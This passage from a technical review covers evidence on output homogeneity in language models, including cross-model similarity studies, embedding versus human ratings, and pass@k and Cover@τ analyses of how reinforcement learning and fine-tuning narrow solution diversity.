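The trend analysis covers Reddit stories, computer-science abstracts and articles from Patch, an American network of local news sites. Sourati and colleagues calculated the variance of complexity for each month from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch. They tested for a sudden change when ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022 and for a change in the trend afterwards. They also used a Granger test to check whether past AI use and past variance together predict later variance better than past variance alone. They estimated AI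 use with Binoculars, a detector that looks for unusually predictable text.

| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Sudden change | Trend afterwards | Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Falling | None clear | Falling faster | p = 0.036 |
| Reddit stories | None clear | None clear | Falling | p = 0.002 |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling | p = 0.114 |

Variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, but the details fit the explanation less well. Sourati and colleagues describe an immediate shock followed by a lasting effect, but variance dropped suddenly only in Patch, where AI use did not predict later variance. A sharp change in the first weeks is hard to attribute to a tool that most contributors had hardly begun to use. The Reddit test is also fragile because looking back 20 months requires estimating 41 coefficients from about 62 usable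 months of data.

Several other changes could produce the same trends:

- **Different authors.** Variance can fall if newcomers write more alike or if unusual writers leave, even when nobody changes their style.
- **Editing and moderation.** A new length limit, template or posting rule can make texts more uniform. This could explain the sudden drop at Patch.
- **Earlier trends.** The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, perhaps because of other writing software or stricter conventions in the field.
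- **The detector.** Binoculars flags predictable prose, so a shift towards plainer human writing could raise the estimate of AI use.

The Granger test can't rule these out, since anything that affects AI use first and variance later will also produce a positive result. Following the same authors over time would remove the effect of newcomers. Measuring variance only among texts the detector classifies as human would show whether it also fell outside obvious AI writing, although that group would still include lightly edited texts.

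Summaries of the research can also confuse less variation in complexity with less complexity. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, describes greater AI use as reducing the complexity of language. But Sourati and colleagues found that complexity varied less between texts, while the average level of the complexity features rose.

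## Testing whether different models give the same answers

Someone who keeps getting the same plot from one model might try another, and a company might send each request to several models. Either step restores variety only if the models differ from one another, which measurements of a single model can't show. Suppose people spread their requests evenly over m models. Two random answers to the same prompt come from the same model with probability 1/m, so their average distance is

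D = (1/m) · D_intra + (1 − 1/m) · D_inter,

where D_intra is the average distance between two answers by one model and D_inter is the average distance between answers by two different models. As m grows, D approaches D_inter. If D_inter is no larger than D_intra, a hundred models offer no more variety than one.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, a NeurIPS paper, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4 into a dataset called Infinity-Chat. For 100 of these, they sampled 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. They then measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. The main paper covers 25 of the models in detail.

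When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

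The paper's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also found the 50 most similar answers among all 1,250. These came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. Jiang and colleagues take the result as a sign that models are hard to tell apart, but they don't say what the number would be if the models were completely interchangeable. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) put that number at about 22, which is how many models appear in a random draw of 50 answers, so the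 observed eight is closer to one than to 22.

### Similarity that comes from sharing a prompt

Jiang and colleagues compare their similarity scores only with those of random pairs of answers, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. These pairs nearly always respond to different requests. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score far higher even if their ideas differ.

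To find out how much higher, Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original answers of 43 of the models. They looked for pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the answers' embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label each answer's main idea.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
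|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

The lowest average similarity between two models that Jiang and colleagues report, 0.71, is therefore about what one would expect if the two models' answers always contained different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues still see a real effect in what remains. In a test of min-p sampling, Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This is weak evidence that different models agree, because each pair comes from a single model. The baseline also excludes pairs that share an idea. People answering the same request would sometimes share an idea, so their answers would probably exceed this baseline too.

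Settling this question would require human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowd workers, but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also reject the claim that the time metaphors form two clusters. In their sample of newer models, a two-dimensional plot captured only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings. On the original answers, three clustering methods found about 4, 5 and 42 or more clusters, so the number of clusters depends mostly on the method. Claude's labels for what each answer compares time to are more informative. The river appears in 90.2% of the original answers, the thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

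The description was therefore wrong, but the correction makes this example look even more uniform. If every model used the river 90.2% of the time, two models asked once each would both use it in 81% of cases. In the newer sample of 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the river's share was still 80.5%. This result doesn't depend on embeddings, so it is better evidence of agreement between models than the similarity scores.

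This result may not generalize. Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics and found that time was among the least varied. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it often as well. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious, describing two visually prominent regions in the plot and stating that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

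### Comparing models with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did include people. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The journal *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, and the figures here come from the 2025 preprint. For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept only seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. These are the average embedding distances between participants:

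| Test | Task | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | List creative uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | Name ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored about as well as people on the originality of individual responses, so the difference appears only when responses are compared with each other. The differences are large, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations. But the significance tests overstate the certainty, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

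Some of the gap on the Alternative Uses test came from the form of the responses. When Wenger and Kenett repeated the comparison with one-word uses only, the gap shrank by about half, with averages of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. They conclude that the models' responses are alike in substance, which is probably right.

The finding that models vary less than people also holds without embeddings, at least on short, structured tests. The models' responses had many more words in common than people's did on all three tests. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of the Divergent Association test in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' word sets. Wenger and Kenett tested no base models, so their results can't show what causes the difference.

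Wenger and Kenett also compared five Llama models with models from different developers. The average distance was 0.441 within the Llama family and 0.445 between developers. They describe the Llama models as slightly more alike, but the difference is not significant. On this test, switching to another company's model gave about as much variety as switching to another Llama model.

### Separating meaning from form

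The main criticism of these studies is that they rely on embeddings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, with three ratings per pair. The raters first judged overall similarity, then similarity in meaning and in form separately. Both mattered to the overall judgement, though meaning mattered more.

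Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

InfoMatch did better on meaning, with a correlation of 0.606. It uses the same embedding model but matches the two answers sentence by sentence, in both directions. This suggests that reducing a whole answer to one vector causes much of the problem. Even BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, reached 0.538. For form, the best predictor was whether both answers used lists (0.590).

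With 90 pairs, these correlations are uncertain. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.22 to 0.58 for embeddings and 0.45 to 0.73 for InfoMatch. Qiu and colleagues edited some answers to vary their form without changing their content, so the weak correlation with form may partly reflect those edits.

### A normalized score

Qiu and colleagues then used 25 metrics to compare 18 models on 279 requests, with at least 30 answers per model to each request. Distances on different metrics have different scales, so they defined a normalized similarity between models:

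N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

D_random is the average distance between random pairs of answers, drawn from all models and requests. N is 1 if answers by different models are as close as answers by the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

For embeddings, N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.905. For opening templates, which are stock ways of beginning an answer, N = (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068) = 0.033 / 0.289, or about 0.115. Different models are therefore nearly as close in overall meaning as one model is to itself, but each has its own habits for starting an answer. The last column here is a simpler comparison, D_inter divided by D_intra:

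| Metric | D_intra | D_inter | D_random | N | D_inter / D_intra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 1.74 |
| InfoMatch | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 | 1.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 | 1.12 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 | 1.12 |
| Opening template | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 | 4.76 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. This fits the N column, but N has the same weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the original study. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so their embeddings are far apart, which makes N high almost automatically. If D_random were 0.30, closer to the distance between different ideas about the same request, N for embeddings would be only 0.62.

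In the ratio column, embeddings separate the models more than InfoMatch or word overlap does. The word-overlap ratio can't rise much, because distances within a single model are already close to their maximum of 1. Qiu and colleagues recommend treating N as a relative ranking and reporting the raw distances with it. Opening templates separate the models clearly by either calculation. By raw distance, a second model also adds some variety of meaning. Answers from two models were further apart than two answers from one model, by 74% in embedding distance and 22% in InfoMatch.

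### Whether models are becoming more alike

Patel and colleagues report that models are converging. They gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 the Alternative Uses test and Infinity-Chat's 100 requests, and collected one answer per model to each prompt. They grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different developers within each period.

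On Alternative Uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On Infinity-Chat it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues recalculated both trends 1,000 times with different models representing each developer, and distance fell every time, so the trend doesn't depend on a few models. The recalculation doesn't show how much the trend depends on the prompts, and the Alternative Uses test had only ten objects. Patel and colleagues also embedded each list of uses as a single text, so the trend could reflect longer lists, which cover more of the same obvious uses. They say future work should check response length.

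Qiu and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They also found convergence in embeddings, but not on most other measures:

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance | −10.0% |
| InfoMatch | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | +3.2% |
| BLEU | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
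| Opening template | +85.1% |
| Closing template | +169.0% |

Distance between models changed significantly on 21 of the 25 metrics and rose on 14 of them. Distance within a model changed significantly on 22 and fell on 17. By most of these measures, newer models repeat themselves more but differ more from one another.

The two studies agree about embeddings, so they disagree mainly about what else to count. Counting how many metrics rose or fell can't settle this, because some differences, such as a new closing line, don't help a user who wants a new idea. Among the measures of meaning, embeddings and InfoMatch changed by about the same amount in opposite directions. InfoMatch agreed better with human raters, but its rise may partly reflect differences in length rather than ideas. The models' answers became more different in length, and a longer answer has more sentences without a counterpart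 in a shorter one. The five model families also give only ten pairs of models per year, and Qiu and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling requests, not models.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) asks 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a language, a dance or a colour, which avoids the problem of comparing long texts. It scores how surprising each model's choices are. Among models of similar size from the same developer, it found no significant correlation between release order and surprise (−0.12, p = 0.42).

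Individual models repeat themselves more on most of the metrics that Qiu and colleagues used. Different models are also converging when their answers are compared using whole-answer embeddings, but it is not established that their ideas are converging.

### Post-training and agreement between models

Qiu and colleagues also compared two sets of open models, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, at matching stages of post-training. The average embedding distance between them was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The models also became more alike by InfoMatch, BLEU and ROUGE-L. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both sets, and overlap in their training data may explain part of the convergence. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of safety data from that of other training data.

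Reward models could contribute to this convergence. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward model scores agreed less with the human ratings when the answers were of similar quality. If several developers' reward models favour the same one of two equally good answers, their language models may learn the same preference. The drop in agreement is not strong evidence of a shared bias, because even an accurate judge would find answers of similar quality harder to rank.

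Post-training can also make a model less conventional. In *The One-Word Census*, one release of DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.61 for surprise, while the later V3.2 scored 3.23, the third highest of all the models. The earlier release gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7. The paper attributes the difference to post-training.

### Asking models to be different

Jiang and colleagues originally argued that because min-p sampling had failed, the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method does not show whether prompting could help. The later version of Jiang and colleagues' paper treats training as one part of the solution.

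In Wenger and Kenett's study, a system prompt that asked for bold, original answers and promised $200 for the best score raised the distance between different models' answers from 0.459 to 0.576. That closed about 42% of the gap between models and people. A prompt that asked for bland, unoriginal answers also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from changing the prompt, regardless of what it asks for.

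Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and twelve topics. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised effective rank by 66% within models (17.4 to 28.9) but by only 26% between the models' average answers (6.5 to 8.1). None of the rewordings clearly increased the average distance between models.

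The strongest rewordings also reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the rewordings lowered the quality of the answers. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar limit with prompts meant to steer models away from obvious solutions. These prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still resembled one another, with a heavy emphasis on digital technology.

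## Measuring diversity through repeated sampling for code, mathematics and search

When a program can check the answers, an evaluator can measure how much variety helps. For example, a programmer can run twenty candidate programs through the same tests and keep one that passes. The failures waste only computing time if the candidates take different approaches, but the last nineteen tries add nothing if all twenty repeat the same mistake.

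### Pass@k and its estimator

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. On a benchmark with two problems, for example, model A might solve each one with a probability of 0.1 per try, while model B solves the first with a probability of 0.9 per try and never solves the second.

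| Tries (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.495 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Model A overtakes model B at seven tries and eventually solves almost every problem. A benchmark that samples one answer per problem would show only B's lead. B is the better choice for someone who asks once and can't check the answer, while A is better for someone who has a reliable test and can make fifty tries.

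Pass@k depends on both accuracy and variety, so a high score at large k doesn't by itself mean that a model's answers are varied. The clearest sign of narrowing is a score that rises at k = 1 and falls at large k.

In practice p is unknown, and the evaluator estimates pass@k from n sampled answers, of which c are correct. The standard estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5, there are 252 possible choices and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. It is unbiased (right on average) because every choice of five answers is a fair sample of five independent tries. Putting c/n into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. That shortcut is too low on average, because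 overestimating p raises the score by less than underestimating it lowers the score.

It also helps to sample more answers than the largest k. When n equals k, the estimator is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If both are 1,024, a problem with a success probability of 1 in 1,024 would count as solved in 63% of evaluations and unsolved in the rest.

### Before and after training with verifiable rewards

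In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained directly from them. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6.

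The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them, typically when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, the trained models' initial lead of nearly 30% also disappeared. Coding models showed the same pattern, but the models they were trained from had already been through other post-training, so that comparison covers only the reinforcement learning step.

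The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO. These are the percentages of problems solved on two test sets, one similar to the training problems (Omni-MATH) and one different (MATH500):

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
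| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 steps, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems than the base model at k = 256. After 150 steps, it solved only about seven fewer, and it was still ahead on MATH500. Models trained with three of the six algorithms tested also slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH at k = 256. The paper's claim that base models solve more problems at large k is therefore too general, because the result depends on how long training lasts.

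Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. This is weak evidence because so few problems are involved. Even if gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as four losses and no gains would have a probability of one in eight. The conclusion rests more on the same trend appearing in many models. In one exception, from a printed range of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved a problem that its starting model never did, though it solved fewer overall (20 against 23).

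Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's token entropy slightly improved pass@k but didn't close the gap between the two models. Training with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) gave a much lower pass@128 than training without one, although in the theory of reward training a penalty should preserve variety.

Post-training can also raise the whole curve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on answers from a much stronger model, clearly beat its base model at both small and large k. Those answers included solutions that the base model might never have found. None of these comparisons measures the effects of safety training, because the rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct.

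### Lucky guesses

A model can also score well at large k by guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem when given 8,192 tries. (This is an aligned model, but they call it the base model because their own training started from it.) Picking at random from the 30 values gives an 89% chance of hitting the right answer to a problem at least once in 64 tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would still have a 64% chance of including the right one.

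Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could occasionally answer them without reasoning, and the curves still looked similar. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model relied more on luck. Code is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

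However, judging the reasoning is harder than checking the answer. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses CoT-Pass@K, a metric that counts a try as successful only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. The paper reports that training improved correct reasoning at every k. That result is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' manual checks, which found sound reasoning about equally often in the two models. The metric's reliability also depends on the person or system grading the reasoning.

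Dragoi and colleagues propose a different correction, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its tries. In the example with two problems, Cover@0.2 is 0 for model A and 0.5 for model B. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this score over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, with τ from 0 to 1.

At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight. As k grows, the weight shifts to thresholds near zero, and the weighted average threshold is 1/(k + 1). At k = 128 that is less than 1%, so the score depends mostly on whether a model ever solves a problem and hardly at all on how reliably it does so.

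These are their results, in percent, averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems:

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

KL-Cov, a training method designed to keep token entropy from collapsing, has the best score in every column, so greater reliability can accompany preserved variety during training.

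Cover@τ describes reliability better than pass@k does, but a low success rate can still be useful. With an automatic test, a model that solves a problem in 1% of its tries will find a solution within 256 tries 92% of the time. The right threshold depends on how much compute each try takes and how good the test is. If the test accepts 1% of this model's wrong answers, about half of the answers that pass will be wrong. Pass@k assumes a perfect test, so it is an upper limit on the success rate a user gets.

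### How training loses rare solutions

In theory, training with verifiable rewards and a KL penalty should raise pass@k for every problem that a model can sometimes solve. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would raise a 1% success rate to 99.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) therefore attributes the loss in pass@k to the small number of answers sampled during training.

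GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, none is above average and the problem contributes almost nothing to the update. With eight answers per group, all are wrong 43% of the time for a problem with a 10% success rate, 92% of the time at 1% and 98% of the time at 0.2%. Updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights and can make a rare solution rarer, so the model may stop producing it before it is ever sampled.

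The arithmetic is sound, but Zhou's experiments don't confirm the explanation. Zhou's remedy trains the model normally on problems the base model solved at least once in eight tries, and keeps it close to the base model on the rest. This reportedly raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH from 68.3% to 73.0%. However, the scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, even though Zhou reports 1,000 training updates and Yue's scores come from step 150. The paper therefore can't count as independent confirmation. Zhou also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems but only 201 problems of all kinds, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set.

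Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that variety can also disappear among equally good solutions. They analyze a simple setting where several actions earn a reward of 1 and one earns nothing. Without a KL penalty, GRPO and the older algorithm REINFORCE both end up putting all the probability on a single good action. Whichever action happens to come up more often early on is reinforced more, so it comes up even more often. With a penalty, REINFORCE keeps the probabilities of the good actions in their original proportions, in line with the formula for the optimum.

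Settling on one good method does harm only when a problem needs another, as in Slocum and colleagues' geometry example.

Longer training may help in some cases. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, cite work in which prolonged training partially expanded the set of problems a model could solve. But more training steps shrank that set in Yue and colleagues' experiment, so the duration of training can't be the only factor.

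### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Supervised fine-tuning alone can also lower pass@k. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked mathematics solutions for ten passes through the data. Success on a single try kept improving, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. To see what had changed, they sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and measured three kinds of diversity:

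- Answer diversity is the share of different final answers.
- Operation diversity is the share of different sequences of arithmetic operations, such as an addition followed by a multiplication.
- Semantic diversity compares the embeddings of the full solutions. The paper defines it as their average cosine similarity, although a higher similarity means less diversity.

All three kinds of diversity fell as fine-tuning continued. Operation diversity is the most informative of the three for mathematics because a drop in it means that the model was settling on one way of working out the answer, while lower answer diversity could simply mean fewer errors.

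They explain the effect on pass@k by how much accuracy differs between problems. If e is the average error rate per try and v is the variance of the success probability across problems, then for k of at least 2,

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (e² + v)^(k/2).

Fine-tuning lowered e but raised v, because the model came to solve each problem either nearly always or nearly never. This describes what happened well, but the formula gives only a loose upper limit on the score. For model B in the example above, e is 0.55 and v is about 0.20, so the limit at k = 7 is 0.91, but the true score is 0.50.

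Their remedy, called WiSE-FT, averages the weights of two checkpoints:

w = ½ · w(early) + ½ · w(late).

The early checkpoint comes from the end of the first pass through the data. The averaged model combined the late checkpoint's accuracy with the early one's variety, and in many cases beat both. On MATH500, it scored 5–7% higher than the late checkpoint when the researchers sampled many solutions and selected one by voting or with a reward model. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

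Sampling the late checkpoint at a higher temperature also increased variety, but it lowered accuracy on each try, and pass@k never reached that of the averaged model. Averaging adds no new training data, so the variety must come from what the model had learned by the early checkpoint. The main experiments used models with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on more general reasoning data, diversity again fell, but pass@k still improved, though more slowly.

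Ordinary sampling also wastes attempts on repeated answers. Across Gemma's checkpoints, the best pass@4 on GSM8K was 0.67 with each of three common sampling methods. If the model had submitted its four most probable distinct answers, the score would have been 0.83. Nobody can read those four answers directly from the model, because many different solutions lead to each one, but the gap shows how much repetition lowers the score.

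### Structure and approach in code

Two programs can differ in wording, in structure or in approach. Here are four ways to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

1. A loop adds each number to a variable called "total".
2. The same loop uses a variable called "s".
3. One line passes the whole range of numbers to a built-in sum function.
4. One line computes n(n + 1)/2.

Comparing word counts makes the first two programs look different, although only a name has changed. An evaluator can avoid this error by comparing syntax trees, which represent programs as nested parts, such as a loop that contains an addition. If the evaluator replaces all the variable names with the same placeholder, the first two programs have identical trees. One way to measure the difference between two programs is to divide the number of subtrees they share by the number that occur in either, and subtract the result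 from one.

Comparing syntax trees still counts the third program as different from the first, although both add the numbers one by one. Only the fourth uses a different idea. Running the programs doesn't help, because all four return the same result. Shypula and colleagues could distinguish programs by their outputs only because they had removed the goal from each problem.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used syntax trees to choose varied training data. For each coding problem, they collected correct solutions from several models and listed each solution's subtrees and word sequences. They repeatedly picked the solution that added the most features not yet covered. When people examined 32 problems, about 34% of the sets chosen this way contained at least three distinct solutions, compared with 25% of the random sets, a difference of only three problems.

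More varied structure in the training data also had little effect on search by itself. Training on the selected solutions instead of random ones left pass@256 unchanged on two of four coding benchmarks, raised it by 1.6 points on one and lowered it by 0.5 on another. The selection helped more when Xu and colleagues also added random noise to special tokens in the prompt, so that the model could learn to give different answers under different noise. With noise in both cases, training on selected solutions beat training on random ones by 0.8 to 3.7 points.

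In 2024, Wang, Cassano and colleagues published PlanSearch, an early attempt to vary the approach directly. The model first writes observations about a problem in ordinary language, then combines them into different plans and turns each plan into a program. The researchers found that the diversity of a model's ideas was a good predictor of how much it gained from search. Measuring this diversity requires a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether two programs use the same idea.

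Gurung and colleagues tested whether training on different approaches makes later search more productive. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an aligned model, and coding problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 tries. Their method, GROOT, works in four steps:

1. The model draws up a tree of the decisions involved in solving a problem, such as which algorithm and which data structure to use.
2. It picks several different paths through the tree and describes the approach that each one represents.
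3. In a separate call for each approach, it solves the problem with that approach as a hidden instruction.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the solutions, without the instructions.

They also tried a simpler version that uses verbalized sampling to list approaches with their probabilities. The table shows the percentage of difficult problems solved, averaged over two benchmarks that the model had not trained on. The researchers kept only correct solutions for training, except where noted.

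| Training data per problem | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 independent answers | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 64 independent answers | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 64 independent answers, temperature 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| GROOT, 4 approaches | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| GROOT, 4 approaches, wrong solutions only | 1.1 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Verbalized sampling, 4 approaches | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
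| Verbalized sampling, 4 approaches, wrong solutions only | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

Four varied approaches helped far more than 64 independent answers, and even wrong solutions helped if they were varied. Gurung and colleagues report that varied wrong solutions also beat independent answers from a 235-billion-parameter model.

Variety probably explains only part of the gain. Success on a single try rose from 0.2% to between 1.1% and 1.8%, so the training also made individual answers better, perhaps because the model learned to commit to a plan before writing code. Its successes were still concentrated on a few problems. If every problem had a success rate of 1.4%, pass@64 would be about 59%, not 15.5%. The gain is likely to be smaller on ordinary problems, because these benchmarks contain only problems that the original model nearly always failed, where a new approach has the most room to help.

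### Majority voting

When solutions can't be checked automatically, a common way to choose an answer is majority voting, which means sampling many solutions and taking the most frequent final answer. This works when correct solutions reach the same answer and errors are scattered across many different ones. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will almost certainly be the most frequent, given enough samples.

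If the other 60% of tries all give the same wrong answer, a single try is still right 40% of the time, but a majority vote among 25 tries is right only about 15% of the time, and adding more tries makes it worse. Pass@25 is almost 100% here, so a high pass@k doesn't mean that voting will work. Voting depends more on how varied the wrong answers are than on how varied the answers are overall.

A model that gives the same answer 99% of the time gains almost nothing from voting, whether that answer is right or wrong. Taking 25 samples uses about 25 times as much compute as taking one, and the result is nearly always the same. Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning pushes success rates towards zero or one. This reduces the benefit of voting, which can correct little on problems the model almost always solves or almost always fails.

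Dragoi and colleagues treat majority voting as equivalent to Cover@0.5, the share of problems that a model solves in at least half of its tries. This is accurate only when there are many samples and an answer needs more than half of the votes to win. If the most frequent answer wins, the correct answer can win with 40% of the votes, as in the first example.

As with semantic entropy, samples that agree may all be wrong, and voting can then reinforce the error. If developers train the next model on the winning answers, it will repeat the error even more often. Adding votes from other models helps only if those models make different mistakes.

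## Why safety papers seldom report diversity, and how they could

The people who carry out safety training are best placed to measure its effect on output diversity, because they can compare the same model with and without it. Some do report the drawbacks of safety training, but they tend to count refusals, and few published results pair a safety intervention with a diversity score.

### The costs that safety work reports

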